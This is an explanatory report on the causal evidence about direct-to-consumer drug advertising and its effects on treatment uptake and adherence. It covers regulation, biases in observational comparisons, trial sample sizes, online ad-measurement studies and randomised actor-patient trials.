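# Does Advertising Change Treatment and Medication Adherence? The Causal Evidence and What It Implies for Advertising in AI Answers

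## How drug advertising works and what counts as an effect

Direct-to-consumer advertising is the advertising of prescription drugs to patients. The United States and New Zealand are the only developed countries that freely allow it. Rijo (2026), in *Pharma TV ad spend drops 4% in 2025 as digital gains 21%*, reports that pharmaceutical advertisers in the United States spent $6.9 billion on television and $18.7 billion on digital channels in 2025. Drug makers also promote their products to doctors, mainly through visits by sales representatives, known as detailing.

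A viewer can buy an advertised soft drink directly, but needs a doctor to prescribe an advertised blood thinner and, usually, an insurer to pay for most of it. So the amount of advertising is a poor guide to how much treatment it causes. The same is true of health agencies' vaccination advertisements and companies' sponsored messages in chatbot answers.

### What the law allows

US law regulates what a drug advertisement must contain but lets the company choose its audience. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over prescription drug advertising in 1962. The agency had no explicit rules for consumer advertisements when they first reached television in the early 1980s, and it soon held them to the standard for advertisements aimed at doctors. They had to include a "brief summary" of the drug's side effects, warnings and contraindications (conditions in which a patient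 should not take the drug). This summary can run to several pages. A magazine has room for it but a 30-second commercial does not, and television drug advertising stayed rare.

Since 1969, however, the regulations had let a broadcast advertisement omit the brief summary if the company made "adequate provision" for people to obtain the full labelling, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *FDA Proposes to Eliminate “Adequate Provision” Standard for DTC Broadcast Advertising* (2026). In 1997 the FDA issued draft guidance, which it made final in 1999, explaining how a company could meet that condition. The commercial had to state the drug's major risks (the "major statement") and then point viewers to a website, a toll-free number, a print advertisement or their doctor for the rest. Spending on consumer advertising rose from $985 million in 1996 to more than $4.2 billion in 2005, according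 to *Fair Balance and Adequate Provision in Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Online Banner Advertisements*. Spending had already been growing for a decade before the guidance, so the guidance explains only part of the rise.

In a September 2025 fact sheet, the Department of Health and Human Services called the change a loophole that the FDA created in 1997. Three drug-law attorneys, Levy, Koblitz and Wasserstein (2025, *HPM Fact Sheet*), reject that account. They point out that broadcast advertisements must balance risks against benefits whether or not they carry the brief summary, and that they do so through the major statement. The attorneys' account fits the history better, since the provision is 28 years older than the supposed loophole. That does not show that viewers take in the major statement. The FDA thought it needed improving, and in 2023 set standards for it, including plain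 language, legible text and no distracting music or pictures. Companies still need no approval before they air an advertisement.

Those rules still apply in December 2026, but the FDA has enforced them much more heavily since September 2025, when it announced thousands of warning letters to drug companies. The agency has scheduled a proposed rule for this month that would remove adequate provision and put the whole brief summary back into the commercial. Latham & Watkins thinks this could end most broadcast drug advertising. Axios' *Trump plan could make drug ad safety warnings even longer* (2026) reported that the administration says it is not a ban. Publishing the proposal would only open a comment period, and Zywicki's *FDA’s Back-Door Drug Ad Ban Makes Paternalism Great Again* (2026) still described the rule in November as being in its early stages.

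An outright US ban on drug advertising would face a constitutional obstacle. In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on advertising drug prices and held that the First Amendment protects commercial speech. It also struck down federal restrictions on pharmacies' advertisements in 2002 and a state law on drug marketing in 2011.

New Zealand also allows drug advertising to the public. Under its Medicines Act 1981, companies can advertise approved medicines, except controlled drugs such as opioids, provided that the advertisements do not mislead and that they include safety statements. The government is replacing the Act, and in the Ministry of Health's *Proposals for regulation of advertising in the Medical Products Bill* (2025), officials recommended keeping the permission, with a new power to restrict particular kinds of advertisements, such as those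 for sedatives. A literature review had found both benefits and risks, with neither outweighing the other. Because the country's Bill of Rights Act requires the state to justify limits on expression, this inconclusive evidence favoured continuing to allow advertising. Most other countries presume the opposite. They treat a ban on advertising as part of what makes a drug prescription-only, on the reasoning that if a medicine is too risky or its use too hard to judge without a doctor, companies should not promote it to people who are not doctors.

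### The dispute

The American Medical Association, the largest organisation of US doctors, has called for a ban on drug advertising to consumers. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, petitioned the FDA for one in July 2026. Public Citizen argues that the advertisements persuade more than they inform, citing a study of 97 advertisements from 2018 in which none gave numbers for the drug's risks and only a quarter gave numbers for its benefits. It argues that patients then ask for the drugs they have seen advertised and doctors prescribe them, which leads to treatment that is unnecessary, more expensive than it had to be, or sometimes dangerous. The arthritis drug Vioxx was among the most heavily advertised medicines in the country before its maker withdrew it in 2004 because of cardiac risks.

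Drug companies reply that advertising informs patients and reminds them to take their medicine, and some health economists at least partly agree. In *Assessing the Case Against Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertisements*, Alpert and colleagues (2025) note that research on misleading advertisements mostly rates their content. In one study, reviewers judged 2% of advertisements false and 55% "potentially misleading", but these ratings do not show whether any patient was harmed. The economists also stress that patients get a drug only if their doctor and insurer agree, so either can stop a bad request. They read the evidence as showing that advertising brings untreated people into care, improves adherence and increases the use of unadvertised generics. They concede that patients who start a drug because of advertising take it less regularly than others, which suggests that some of them did not need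 it. They also concede that doctors are themselves targets of drug promotion.

Supporters and critics of drug advertising both believe that it increases prescriptions. They disagree about who the extra patients are and how well doctors judge which of them should get the drug. Vioxx's sales don't settle this, because they include many patients who would have received the drug without advertising. Public Citizen has remarked that there is no evidence of people suffering in countries with a ban, but that doesn't settle it either unless someone has run a study that could detect such suffering.

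### From the advertisement to the medicine cabinet

For a new patient the route has seven steps, and people drop out at each.

1. *Noticing.* The person has to see the advertisement and take something in. What they take in may be lopsided: a 2018 study that Public Citizen cites found that every television advertisement in its sample ran distracting pictures, such as dancing actors, while the narrator read out the risks.
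2. *Recognising a condition.* The viewer connects the message with a symptom or a diagnosis of their own, rightly or wrongly.
3. *Visiting a doctor.* In surveys, 10 to 35% of respondents say that advertising led them to discuss a condition or a drug with their doctor, as *Self-reported responsiveness to direct-to-consumer drug advertising and medication use* reports. These are people's own accounts of why they spoke up.
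4. *Asking for the drug.* Some patients name the brand, others ask whether anything might help, and many say nothing about the advertisement.
5. *Being prescribed something.* The doctor may agree, choose another drug, suggest exercise or do nothing. According to the USC Schaeffer Center's *Should the Government Restrict Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertising?*, the extra visits that advertising produces usually end in a generic or in treatment without drugs.
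6. *Filling the prescription.* The insurer may refuse to pay, or the patient may balk at the price and never collect it.
7. *Continuing.* A drug for high cholesterol or depression does little for someone who stops after the first packet.

Advertising can affect existing patients more directly. Someone who already has a prescription may see a commercial, remember their pills and take one without involving a doctor.

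Because people drop out along the way, an effect can be large at one step and almost gone at a later one. As a hypothetical example, we can compare what happens in a town of 100,000 adults over a year with an advertising campaign and over the same year without it.

| Outcome | Without the campaign | With the campaign | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit a doctor about the condition | 2,000 | 2,300 | +300 (15%) |
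| Ask for the advertised drug | 50 | 250 | +200 (400%) |
| Receive a prescription for any drug of its class | 1,200 | 1,320 | +120 (10%) |
| Fill the prescription | 1,000 | 1,080 | +80 (8%) |
| Still take the drug a year later | 600 | 610 | +10 (under 2%) |

The campaign quintupled requests but had almost no effect on the number of people in treatment a year later. Any claim that "advertising works" must therefore specify the outcome, because evidence of an effect on an early step, such as requests, does not establish an effect on a later one.

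### Effect as a difference between two worlds

The *causal effect*, shown in the last column of the table, is the difference between what happened with the advertisement and what would have happened without it. In the usual notation, Y(1) is a person's outcome if the advertisement runs, and Y(0) is the same person's outcome if it does not. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), and the average effect is the mean of this difference over everyone in the group. In the invented town, the advertisement adds 10 long-term users among 100,000 adults, an average effect of 0.01 percentage points.

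In real data, a researcher sees only one of the two columns, because the town either had the campaign or did not. The researcher has to estimate the missing column from a substitute, such as another town, an earlier year or a randomly chosen group that did not receive the advertising. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the substitute matches the missing column.

Public Citizen and the health department's fact sheet both point out that the share of Americans using prescription drugs rose from 39.0% in 1988–1994 to 49.9% in 2017–2020, and Public Citizen attributes the rise partly to advertising. Advertising may have contributed, but the early 1990s are a poor substitute for a recent America without drug commercials. Between the two periods, the population aged, companies introduced many new medicines, and Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, began to cover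 prescriptions. The figures are therefore consistent with advertising having a large effect or no effect.

An advertisement's measured effect also depends on what "without the advertisement" means. Stopping one brand's commercials while its rivals keep advertising differs from banning all drug commercials. A brand may gain from advertising alongside its rivals even if a ban would barely change total treatment. Other commercials would also fill the airtime, and Alpert and colleagues ask whether those for fast food or unregulated supplements would do more harm than the drug commercials they replaced.

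### Terms for the outcome and its size

*Treatment uptake*, or initiation, means starting a treatment that the person was not using before. If 30 of every 1,000 untreated people start a statin (a cholesterol-lowering drug) in a year with advertising, and 25 would have started without it, advertising raised uptake by 5 per 1,000. The same effect can be described as a 20% increase, which sounds larger.

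*Adherence* is how closely a patient follows the prescription after starting a medicine. Someone who takes a daily pill on 24 days out of 30 has an adherence of 80%. Researchers seldom observe patients taking their medicine, so they often use pharmacy records to compute the *medication possession ratio*, which is the number of days of medicine supplied divided by the number of days in the period. A patient who collects nine 30-day packets in a year has a ratio of 270/365, or 74%, which is below the 80% that researchers usually call high adherence.

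New patients can distort a measure of adherence. Suppose that 1,000 existing patients have an average adherence ratio of 80% and that a campaign brings in 100 new ones who average 50%. The overall average falls to about 77%, even though the existing patients' adherence hasn't changed. To learn whether advertising improves adherence, a researcher has to separate patients who were already taking the drug from those who started because of the advertising.

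*Advertising elasticity* is the percentage change in an outcome for each 1% change in advertising. The Congressional Budget Office, cited by the Department of Health and Human Services, estimated in 2024 that a 10% increase in consumer advertising is associated with a 1% to 2.3% increase in drug spending, an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.23. Spending also rises when patients switch to a more expensive drug, so the estimate doesn't show how much the number of patients increased.

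Three more terms describe where an advertised drug's new users come from and what happens to its competitors. Suppose 1,000 people take a drug in the same class, with 400 on brand A, 300 on brand B and 300 on a generic. After brand A advertises, it has 460 users, B has 270 and the generic has 310.

- *Market expansion* is growth in the number of people who take any drug of the class. Here it is 40, from 1,000 to 1,040.
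- *Business stealing* is a gain at a competitor's expense. If the 30 people who left B all went to A, they account for half of A's 60 new users.
- *Spillover* is an effect of one drug's advertising on the use of other drugs. The generic's 10 extra users are a positive spillover, and B's loss of 30 is a negative one.

Brand A's own sales figures would show only the 60.

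## Why simple comparisons mislead, and how large a study must be

Comparing people who saw an advertisement with people who did not is usually a poor way to measure its effect, because companies pay to reach the people most likely to want the drug, and many of those people would have started it anyway.

Suppose a company advertises a statin in a town of 100,000 adults, and the advertising has no effect. Of these adults, 10,000 have a diagnosis of high cholesterol, and 5% of them will start a statin this year, compared with 0.5% of the other 90,000. The company places its advertisements where people read about cholesterol, so it reaches 80% of the diagnosed adults and 20% of everyone else.

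| Group | Saw the advertisement | Of these, started a statin | Did not see it | Of these, started a statin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed | 8,000 | 400 (5%) | 2,000 | 100 (5%) |
| Everyone else | 18,000 | 90 (0.5%) | 72,000 | 360 (0.5%) |
| All adults | 26,000 | 490 (1.9%) | 74,000 | 460 (0.6%) |

Adults who saw the advertisement were three times as likely to start a statin, even though it changed nobody's behaviour. A researcher who knows the diagnoses can find the true effect of zero by comparing people within each group, but one who has only the bottom row would conclude that advertising tripled uptake.

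A single advertisement changes behavior so little that even slight targeting can create a much larger difference between viewers and non-viewers than the advertisement does. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, consider an online advertisement that costs half a cent to show and a product that earns $30 per sale. The advertisement breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000 to buy. If the company picked viewers whose chance of buying was already 10 percentage points higher than non-viewers', the difference due to targeting is 600 times that break-even effect. If their chance was only one percentage point higher, the difference is 60 times the effect.

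Companies also choose where and when to advertise, which can bias an estimate in either direction. Alpert, Lakdawalla and Sood, in *Prescription Drug Advertising and Drug Utilization*, point out that a company may advertise most where demand is already high, which makes advertising look more effective than it is. It may also advertise more for a disease that doctors underdiagnose, or when a competitor launches a new drug. In the second case, advertising might keep sales flat when they would otherwise have fallen, and so look ineffective. Sinkinson and Starc (2015), in *Ask Your Doctor?*, found that one drug's advertising affected the sales of others, an effect that this kind of bias would have hidden in an ordinary regression. They avoided the problem by using a natural experiment, as other researchers have done with insurance reform and the borders between television markets.

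### Asking people what they remember

Surveys can also mislead because people who remember an advertisement differ from those who saw it and forgot. Someone with sore hands is more likely to remember a commercial for an arthritis drug, and someone who already takes the drug is even more likely to.

Suppose that 10,000 people all see the same commercial and that 500 of them already take the drug it advertises. If 60% of the users remember the commercial and 20% of the others do, then 2,200 people remember it, of whom 300 (14%) take the drug. Among the 7,800 who don't remember it, 200 (under 3%) take the drug. A survey would find a fivefold difference in drug use between the two groups, even though everyone saw the commercial and it had no effect, because taking the drug made people more likely to remember the commercial.

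Asking people whether advertising influenced them does not solve this. Some respondents in *Self-reported responsiveness to direct-to-consumer drug advertising and medication use* said that advertising led them to talk to their doctor. They may be right, but they cannot know whether they would have raised the subject anyway. People may also be influenced by a commercial they have forgotten.

### A real association: asthma drugs

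Regional data do not rely on people's memory. *Effect of Direct-to-Consumer Advertising on Asthma Medication Sales and Healthcare Use* (2015) covered 75 US media markets from 2005 to 2009, when companies advertised four asthma medicines (Advair, Asmanex, Singulair and Symbicort). The researchers combined television ratings for the advertisements with pharmacy sales and claims from commercially insured patients. After adjustment, each additional televised advertisement was associated with 2% higher sales of the advertised drugs (95% confidence interval 1% to 3%) and 2% more emergency department visits for asthma (1% to 4%), but not with hospital admissions or outpatient visits.

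This was an ecological study, which means it compared areas rather than individuals. It cannot show whether the people who saw the commercials bought the medicines, or whether the commercials came first. If companies bought more airtime in places or periods with worse asthma, sales and emergency visits would both have been higher even if advertising had no effect. The increase in emergency visits fits that explanation well, but it would also fit a harmful effect of advertising, such as patients switching to a drug that controlled their asthma less well.

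The outpatient result makes it harder to interpret the association as causal. New patients need a prescription, so if advertising were bringing many of them into treatment, we would expect more doctor visits. Existing patients might have refilled their prescriptions more often, which needs no extra visit, but the association alone is not enough to tell whether the commercials were the reason.

### Controlling for what the advertiser knew

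Without an experiment or a natural experiment, the best remedy is to control for the information the advertiser used to target people. If two people look identical to the advertiser, it cannot have targeted one of them for being more likely to buy. Any difference in the advertising they saw must come from something else, such as which magazine happened to carry the advertisement that month.

Magazines suit this approach because advertisers buy a page for the whole readership and cannot pick individual readers. In *Private Profits and Public Health*, Avery and colleagues (2007) studied advertisements for products that help smokers quit. They linked a survey of people's magazine reading and smoking to an archive of print advertisements to estimate how many of these advertisements each smoker could have seen. Smokers who could have seen more of them were more likely to try to quit and more likely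 to succeed. Some bought the products, but others quit without any aid, which would be a spillover from advertising a product to quitting without one.

Reverse causality remains possible, because a smoker who has already decided to quit may start reading the health magazines in which these advertisements appear. Avery and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias their estimates upward, but report that their main results held up under a series of checks. It also helps that studies using similar data do not always find an effect. Kenkel, Mathios and Wang studied magazine advertising for menthol cigarettes with individual-level data, starting with simple models and then adding controls. They found no evidence that the advertising affected whether people smoked, how much they smoked, whether they chose menthols or whether they tried to quit. The magazine evidence on quitting therefore deserves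 more weight than the asthma association, though it depends on the survey having measured whatever led people both to read the magazines and to quit.

### Reanalysing trials as if nobody had randomised them

Researchers can test such controls directly in online advertising. They can take a randomised trial, discard its control group, estimate the effect from the remaining data and compare that estimate with the trial's result.

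In 2011, Lewis, Rao and Reiley used online experiments to identify a problem they called activity bias. People must be online to see an online advertisement, and those who are online more on a given day do more of everything there. In one experiment, users searched for the advertised brand much more on the day they saw its advertisement than on recent days, for reasons that had nothing to do with the advertisement. In another, many more people than usual signed up with the advertiser's competitor on the day they saw the advertisement, although the advertisement had minimal effect on those sign-ups.

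Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, ran the test on 15 trials at Facebook, each with between 2 million and 140 million users. Facebook auctions each chance to show a user an advertisement. If the campaign under study won the auction for someone in the control group, Facebook showed that person the runner-up's advertisement instead. The control group therefore saw what it would have seen if the campaign had never run.

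Only some users in the test group saw the campaign, mostly for reasons other than chance. Users had to visit Facebook to see it, which introduces activity bias. Facebook's system also learned during the campaign which users tended to buy and was more likely to show them the advertisements. Rival advertisers' bids then affected which of the remaining users saw the campaign. The researchers compared users who saw the advertisements with users who did not, first directly and then with increasingly detailed controls for age, sex, neighbourhood, activity on Facebook and a score that summarised thousands of behaviours.

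One of the trials tested a retailer's campaign on 25.5 million users. The randomised comparison showed that the advertisements raised purchases by 73% among those who saw them. Users who saw them bought 3.16 times as often as users who did not, an apparent increase of 216%. (The manuscript prints 316%, which is the ratio, not the increase.) Matching users on age and sex gave 222%, which was no better. With all the controls, most methods gave between 74% and 100%, reasonably close to the randomised result.

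The same methods failed badly in other trials. In two trials where the true increase was 2.4%, the best method gave an increase of 1,306% in one, and nearly all the methods gave a decrease in the other. In half of the 14 trials that measured purchases, the estimates were off by more than a factor of three regardless of the method. An analyst could not have told from the data which estimates were wrong, because the matched groups looked alike on the recorded variables in every trial. In some trials, a missing variable would have had to contain more information than all the recorded ones combined to account for the difference between the estimate and the true effect.

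The approach still failed with better data and newer methods. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) repeated the exercise in *Close Enough?* with 663 trials and more than 5,000 facts about each user. They tried a matching method, which compares users with a similar predicted chance of seeing the advertisement. They also tried double machine learning, which predicts both who will see the advertisement and who will buy, and estimates the effect from what the predictions leave unexplained. The table gives the median estimated increase in each outcome.

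| Outcome | Randomised trial | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The true effect was smallest for final steps, and there the better method overstated it almost fivefold. Both methods were more accurate when a campaign sought new customers than when it targeted people who had already dealt with the company. Gordon and colleagues attribute the errors more to the data than to the models, because Facebook does not keep a full record of the information its system had at each auction, so researchers cannot control for it afterwards.

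Most of these advertisers were shops or travel, finance and media companies, and a television station cannot select viewers individually as Facebook does, so the errors may be smaller for television drug advertising. But drug companies now spend more on digital channels than on television, and claims about online drug campaigns deserve little trust if they rest on comparing viewers with non-viewers, however many variables the analyst has controlled for.

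### How many people a trial needs

Randomisation removes these biases because chance decides who may see the advertisement. But two randomly chosen groups will still differ a little in how many people start a treatment, even if neither sees any advertising, and a trial has to be large enough for the effect to stand out from this noise.

For an outcome that either happens or does not, the number of people needed in each arm is approximately

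n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share who start treatment without the advertisement and p₂ the share who start with it. The value of z₁ depends on the significance level. At the usual 5% level it is 1.96, and a trial of an advertisement that has no effect will wrongly find one one time in twenty. The value of z₂ depends on the *power*, the probability that the trial detects an effect of this size if it exists. For 80% power it is 0.84.

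The standard error, the typical size of the chance difference between the arms, is the square root of [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n. The true difference has to be 1.96 standard errors to reach the significance threshold on average, and another 0.84 to clear it 80% of the time. Setting p₂ − p₁ equal to this total of 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives the sample-size formula.

Suppose that 1.0% of people would start a treatment without an advertisement and 1.1% with it. Then

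n = 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0109) / 0.001² ≈ 163,000 people per arm.

A study needs 326,000 people to detect a 10% increase in uptake. At this size, about 1,630 people start treatment in the control arm and 1,793 in the advertising arm. The difference is 163, with a standard error of 58. Because the sample-size formula squares the difference, detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people.

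In a trial with 10,000 people per arm, we would expect 100 starts without the advertisement and 110 with it, and the difference would have a standard error of 14. The trial would detect the effect only about 11% of the time. To be significant, the observed difference would have to be at least 28 starts, nearly three times the true number. A significant estimate from a small trial is therefore likely to be a large exaggeration. If the result is not significant, that does not show that the advertisement failed, because a trial of this size could easily miss an increase from 1.0% to 1.2%.

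The formula also assumes that people's outcomes are independent. If a trial randomises whole media markets, people in the same market share doctors, insurers and local news, so each extra person adds less information. The usual correction is to multiply the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people per market and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are within a market. With 1,000 people per market and a ρ of just 0.01, the trial needs about eleven times as many people.

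### When most people never see the advertisement

A trial can assign people to be shown an advertisement but cannot make them look at their phones. The *intention-to-treat effect* is the average effect on everyone assigned to be shown it, whether or not they saw it. If the advertisement affects only those who see it, then

intention-to-treat effect = share who saw it × effect on those who saw it.

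This dilution means that a trial needs more people. If half of the advertising arm sees the advertisement, the difference between the arms is half as large and the trial needs about four times as many people. In general, the number needed grows with the inverse square of the share exposed. The next table assumes, as before, that the advertisement raises uptake from 1.0% to 1.1% in those who see it.

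| Share of the advertising arm that sees it | Uptake in the whole arm | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.100% | 163,000 |
| 50% | 1.050% | 637,000 |
| 25% | 1.025% | 2.5 million |
| 10% | 1.010% | 15.6 million |

In the median Facebook trial that Gordon and colleagues analysed, 77% of the test group saw the campaign, so the study must be about 70% larger than if everyone had seen it. In the retailer's trial only 37% did, so the study must be seven times as large.

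A researcher can estimate the effect on people who saw the advertisement by dividing the intention-to-treat effect by the share exposed. In the retailer's trial, purchases rose by 0.012 percentage points across the whole test group. Dividing by 0.37, the share who saw the campaign, gives an effect of about 0.03 points on those people. The standard error grows by the same factor, so the division adds no precision.

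Dropping the people who never saw the advertisement would leave the two arms no longer comparable, because the researcher can identify these people in the advertising arm but not their counterparts in the control arm. A platform can sometimes solve this by predicting, in both arms, who would have seen the advertisement, as Google does by simulating the auction. The trial can then leave out everyone else without losing the benefit of randomisation.

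### Why large trials can still be uninformative

*The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) examined 25 trials of online advertising by large US retailers and financial companies. Most of the trials reached millions of people. The advertising cost $2.8 million, but the median 95% confidence interval for the return on that spending was more than 100 percentage points wide. With an interval 100 points wide, a company whose best estimate was a 20% profit could not rule out a 30% loss or a 70% profit.

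The reason is that people shop irregularly, so sales vary enormously from person to person. In a typical retail campaign from the 2013 draft, average sales were $7 per person, with a standard deviation of $75. The company spent 14 cents per person on the campaign. To earn a 25% return at a 50% profit margin, it had to raise average sales by 35 cents. With a million people in each arm, a 35-cent increase is 3.3 standard errors, which a trial will usually detect. With 100,000 in each arm, it is about one standard error, and the trial would miss the effect of this very profitable campaign 74% of the time.

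The size a trial needs also depends on the question. Ten of the 25 trials were large enough to reliably detect whether a break-even campaign had any effect on sales or sign-ups. Only three were large enough to reliably distinguish a 50% return from a 0% return, and none could distinguish 10% from 0%. To make that last distinction, the median retail trial would have had to be 61 times larger, and the median trial of sign-ups for financial accounts 1,241 times larger.

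Starting a medicine is more like opening a financial account than buying groceries, because few people do it in any month and each one who does may be worth a lot to the company. To judge health effects, though, we usually need to know whether more people started treatment, which is easier to determine than whether the campaign made money. Even a very large trial can fail to detect an increase. Of the 14 Facebook trials that measured purchases, six found no statistically significant increase.

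Showing each person more advertisements makes an effect easier to detect, because it should increase the effect without increasing the noise. One retailer in Lewis and Rao's data spent 11 cents per person in one campaign and 39 cents in the next, and the uncertainty in its estimated return fell from 57 percentage points to 15. Data on people's earlier purchases also help by accounting for some of the variation between people. Lewis and Rao caution that their results may not apply to small firms or new products. A newly launched drug has few users without advertising, so extra patients from a campaign would be easier to detect than the same number for a drug that millions already take.

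## Trials that randomise a patient's request or a viewing session

Advertising trials need very large samples. Researchers can use smaller ones if they randomise a later step, such as what a patient says to the doctor, or measure an earlier one, such as what viewers say they intend to do. Such a trial can establish the effect at that step with high certainty, but not at the others.

### Asking the doctor for an antidepressant

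In the best-known example, Kravitz, Epstein and colleagues (*Influence of patients' requests for direct-to-consumer advertised antidepressants*, 2005) sent actors posing as new patients to 152 family doctors and general internists in Sacramento, San Francisco and Rochester, New York. The actors made 298 visits between May 2003 and May 2004. Each doctor had agreed to see two actors but did not know who they would be or when they would come.

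Each actor played one of two patients, whom Epstein, Shields and colleagues (2007) describe in *Exploring and Validating Patient Concerns*. The first was a 48-year-old woman with wrist pain and major depression. Her mood had been getting worse for a month, she had little appetite or energy, and she woke too early. The second was a 45-year-old woman with back pain and an adjustment disorder, which is an excessive reaction to a stressful event. She had accepted a voluntary layoff, felt tired and had trouble falling asleep three or four nights a week. Antidepressants are an established treatment for major depression, but Kravitz said there was no evidence to support them for adjustment disorder, in the US National Institute of Mental Health release *Actor-Patients' Requests for Medications Boost Prescribing for Depression* (2005).

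The researchers randomly assigned one of three scripts to each visit. In the brand-specific version, the patient said she had seen a television advertisement for the antidepressant Paxil and wondered whether it might help. In the general version, she said she had watched a television programme about depression and wondered whether a medicine might help. In the third version, she described her symptoms and asked for nothing. Each doctor was due to see one patient with each condition.

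| Request | Major depression: visits | Prescribed an antidepressant | Received minimally acceptable care | Adjustment disorder: visits | Prescribed an antidepressant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paxil by name | 51 | 53% | 90% | 49 | 55% |
| "A medicine" | 50 | 76% | 98% | 49 | 39% |
| None | 48 | 31% | 56% | 51 | 10% |

Asking for Paxil raised prescribing by 22 percentage points in major depression and by 45 points in adjustment disorder. The cell sizes imply rough 95% confidence intervals of 3 to 41 points and 29 to 61 points. These estimates are imprecise, but the effects are large enough for a small trial to detect. Detecting a rise from 10% to 55% takes only about 13 visits per group, by the sample-size formula given earlier.

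Without a request, doctors prescribed an antidepressant three times as often for major depression as for adjustment disorder. When the patient named Paxil, they prescribed about equally often for both. After a general request, they still prescribed more often for major depression than for adjustment disorder, and more often for major depression than when the patient named Paxil. Doctors might be warier of a patient who repeats a commercial, but they would then probably have been warier when the patient had the milder condition, and they were not.

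Many of the patients who asked for Paxil received something else. According to NIMH, when they got a prescription, it was for Paxil or its generic equivalent about 25% of the time in major depression and 60% in adjustment disorder. The other prescriptions are a possible source of spillover, since a request for one brand can lead to the sale of a competing drug. Requests also affected the diagnosis. In major depression, doctors recorded a mental health diagnosis in 88% of visits with a request and 65% of those without one. In adjustment disorder, the figures were 50% and 18%.

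Minimally acceptable care meant at least one of the following: an antidepressant, a referral to a mental health specialist, or a follow-up visit within two weeks. Of the depressed patients who asked for nothing, 44% received none of these. Both sides of the dispute over advertising can therefore cite this trial, and the paper's conclusion was that advertising might both prevent undertreatment and promote overtreatment. The trial could not test whether the extra prescriptions help patients, because the patients were actors.

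In Kravitz and Halpern (2006), *Direct-to-Consumer Drug Ads, Patient Autonomy, and the Responsible Exercise of Power*, the lead investigator took the result to mean that doctors tend to comply with requests where guidelines give no clear answer. But in the 199 visits with a request, doctors refused to prescribe an antidepressant to 36% of the patients with depression and 53% of those with adjustment disorder, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of a follow-up analysis.

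How well the doctor listened may have mattered too. The actors carried hidden recorders, and Epstein and colleagues scored 278 recordings on how far the doctor explored the patient's concerns and responded sympathetically. In the lowest-scoring third of visits, prescribing depended heavily on whether the patient asked for a drug, and the researchers detected no influence of her condition. Depressed patients who made no request got an antidepressant in 6% of these visits and in 36% of the others. In the other visits, the request and the condition had about equal influence. However, the trial did not randomise how well doctors listened, and the estimates for the lowest-scoring visits are extremely imprecise.

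About half of the doctors the researchers approached took part, and those who declined might have responded differently. In 13% of visits, the doctor suspected that the patient was an actor. All the patients were white, middle-aged women with insurance, seeing the doctor for the first time. Doctors may find it easier or harder to refuse a patient they have known for years.

A more basic limit is that the trial randomised the request, with actors following a script to mention Paxil, and not the advertisement. It shows what doctors do when a patient asks, but not how many patients ask because of a commercial. Evidence on that earlier step still comes mainly from surveys. *Medical Students and Clinicians’ Perceptions of Social Media Direct-to-Consumer Advertising* (Willis, Tham and colleagues, 2026) found that respondents who worked both online and in person reported more requests for drugs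 promoted on social media than those who worked only in person. But 85 of the 98 respondents were medical students, and the survey could not establish that the promotion caused the requests.

### Asking for a named painkiller

McKinlay, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2014) used videos instead of visits to test how requests for painkillers affect prescribing. They showed 192 primary care doctors from six US states videos of actors playing patients, and recorded what the doctors would prescribe. One patient had symptoms that strongly suggested sciatica, and half the time asked for the opioid oxycodone. The other had knee osteoarthritis, and half the time asked for Celebrex, a branded anti-inflammatory. Otherwise, the patients asked for something to help with the pain.

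Of the doctors whose sciatica patient asked for oxycodone, 19.8% would have prescribed it, compared with 1% of the others. For Celebrex the figures were 53% and 24%. Neither the patient's characteristics nor the doctor's detectably affected whether the request succeeded. With 192 doctors, however, the study could have detected only a large difference.

These numbers are not directly comparable with those for antidepressants. The comparison group in the painkiller trial also asked for help, so the trial measured the effect of naming a drug. Its main outcome was a prescription for that drug, whereas Kravitz and colleagues counted any antidepressant. Much of the effect was a switch from one painkiller to another. Patients who asked for Celebrex were much less likely to get an older anti-inflammatory, and those who asked for oxycodone were less likely to get a weak opioid and more likely to get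 a strong one. The trial is therefore better evidence that requests change which drug patients get than that they bring more people into treatment. In their conference abstract, *Do patient medication requests affect primary care physician prescribing?* (2013), the researchers expected such requests to raise costs, because companies mainly advertise expensive branded drugs.

The oxycodone request had nothing to do with advertising. According to a companion paper, *Physician assessments of drug seeking behavior*, the patient said that one of a spouse's leftover pills from dental surgery had worked amazingly well. Doctors evidently respond to requests from many sources. If an advertisement leads a patient to name a drug that a relative would have recommended anyway, the advertisement's effect is smaller than the effect of the request.

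### Watching drug advertisements

Other researchers have randomised the viewing and measured its effect on what people say immediately afterwards. For *Association of Direct-to-Consumer Advertising of Prescription Drugs With Consumer Health-Related Intentions* (2022), Eisenberg, Singh and Sood recruited 2,874 American adults under 65 from a national survey panel. All were at risk of cardiovascular disease because they had high cholesterol, smoked or were overweight. Each watched five one-minute advertisements and then answered a questionnaire.

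The 952 people in the control group saw advertisements for products such as consumer electronics. Another 964 saw real television commercials for the heart drugs Brilinta, Entresto, Repatha and Xarelto, and 958 saw the same commercials with the drugs' prices added. Adding prices made no significant difference to any outcome, so the main analysis combined the two groups that saw drug commercials.

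| Outcome | Drug advertisements compared with other advertisements |
|---|---|
| "Very likely" to switch medication | +0.4 percentage points |
| "Very unlikely" to switch medication | −5 points |
| "Very likely" to search for the drug online | +2 points |
| "Very unlikely" to search for the drug online | −6 points |
| Ask a doctor or an insurer about the drug | No significant difference |
| Take medication as directed | No significant difference |
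| Exercise more or eat better | No significant difference |

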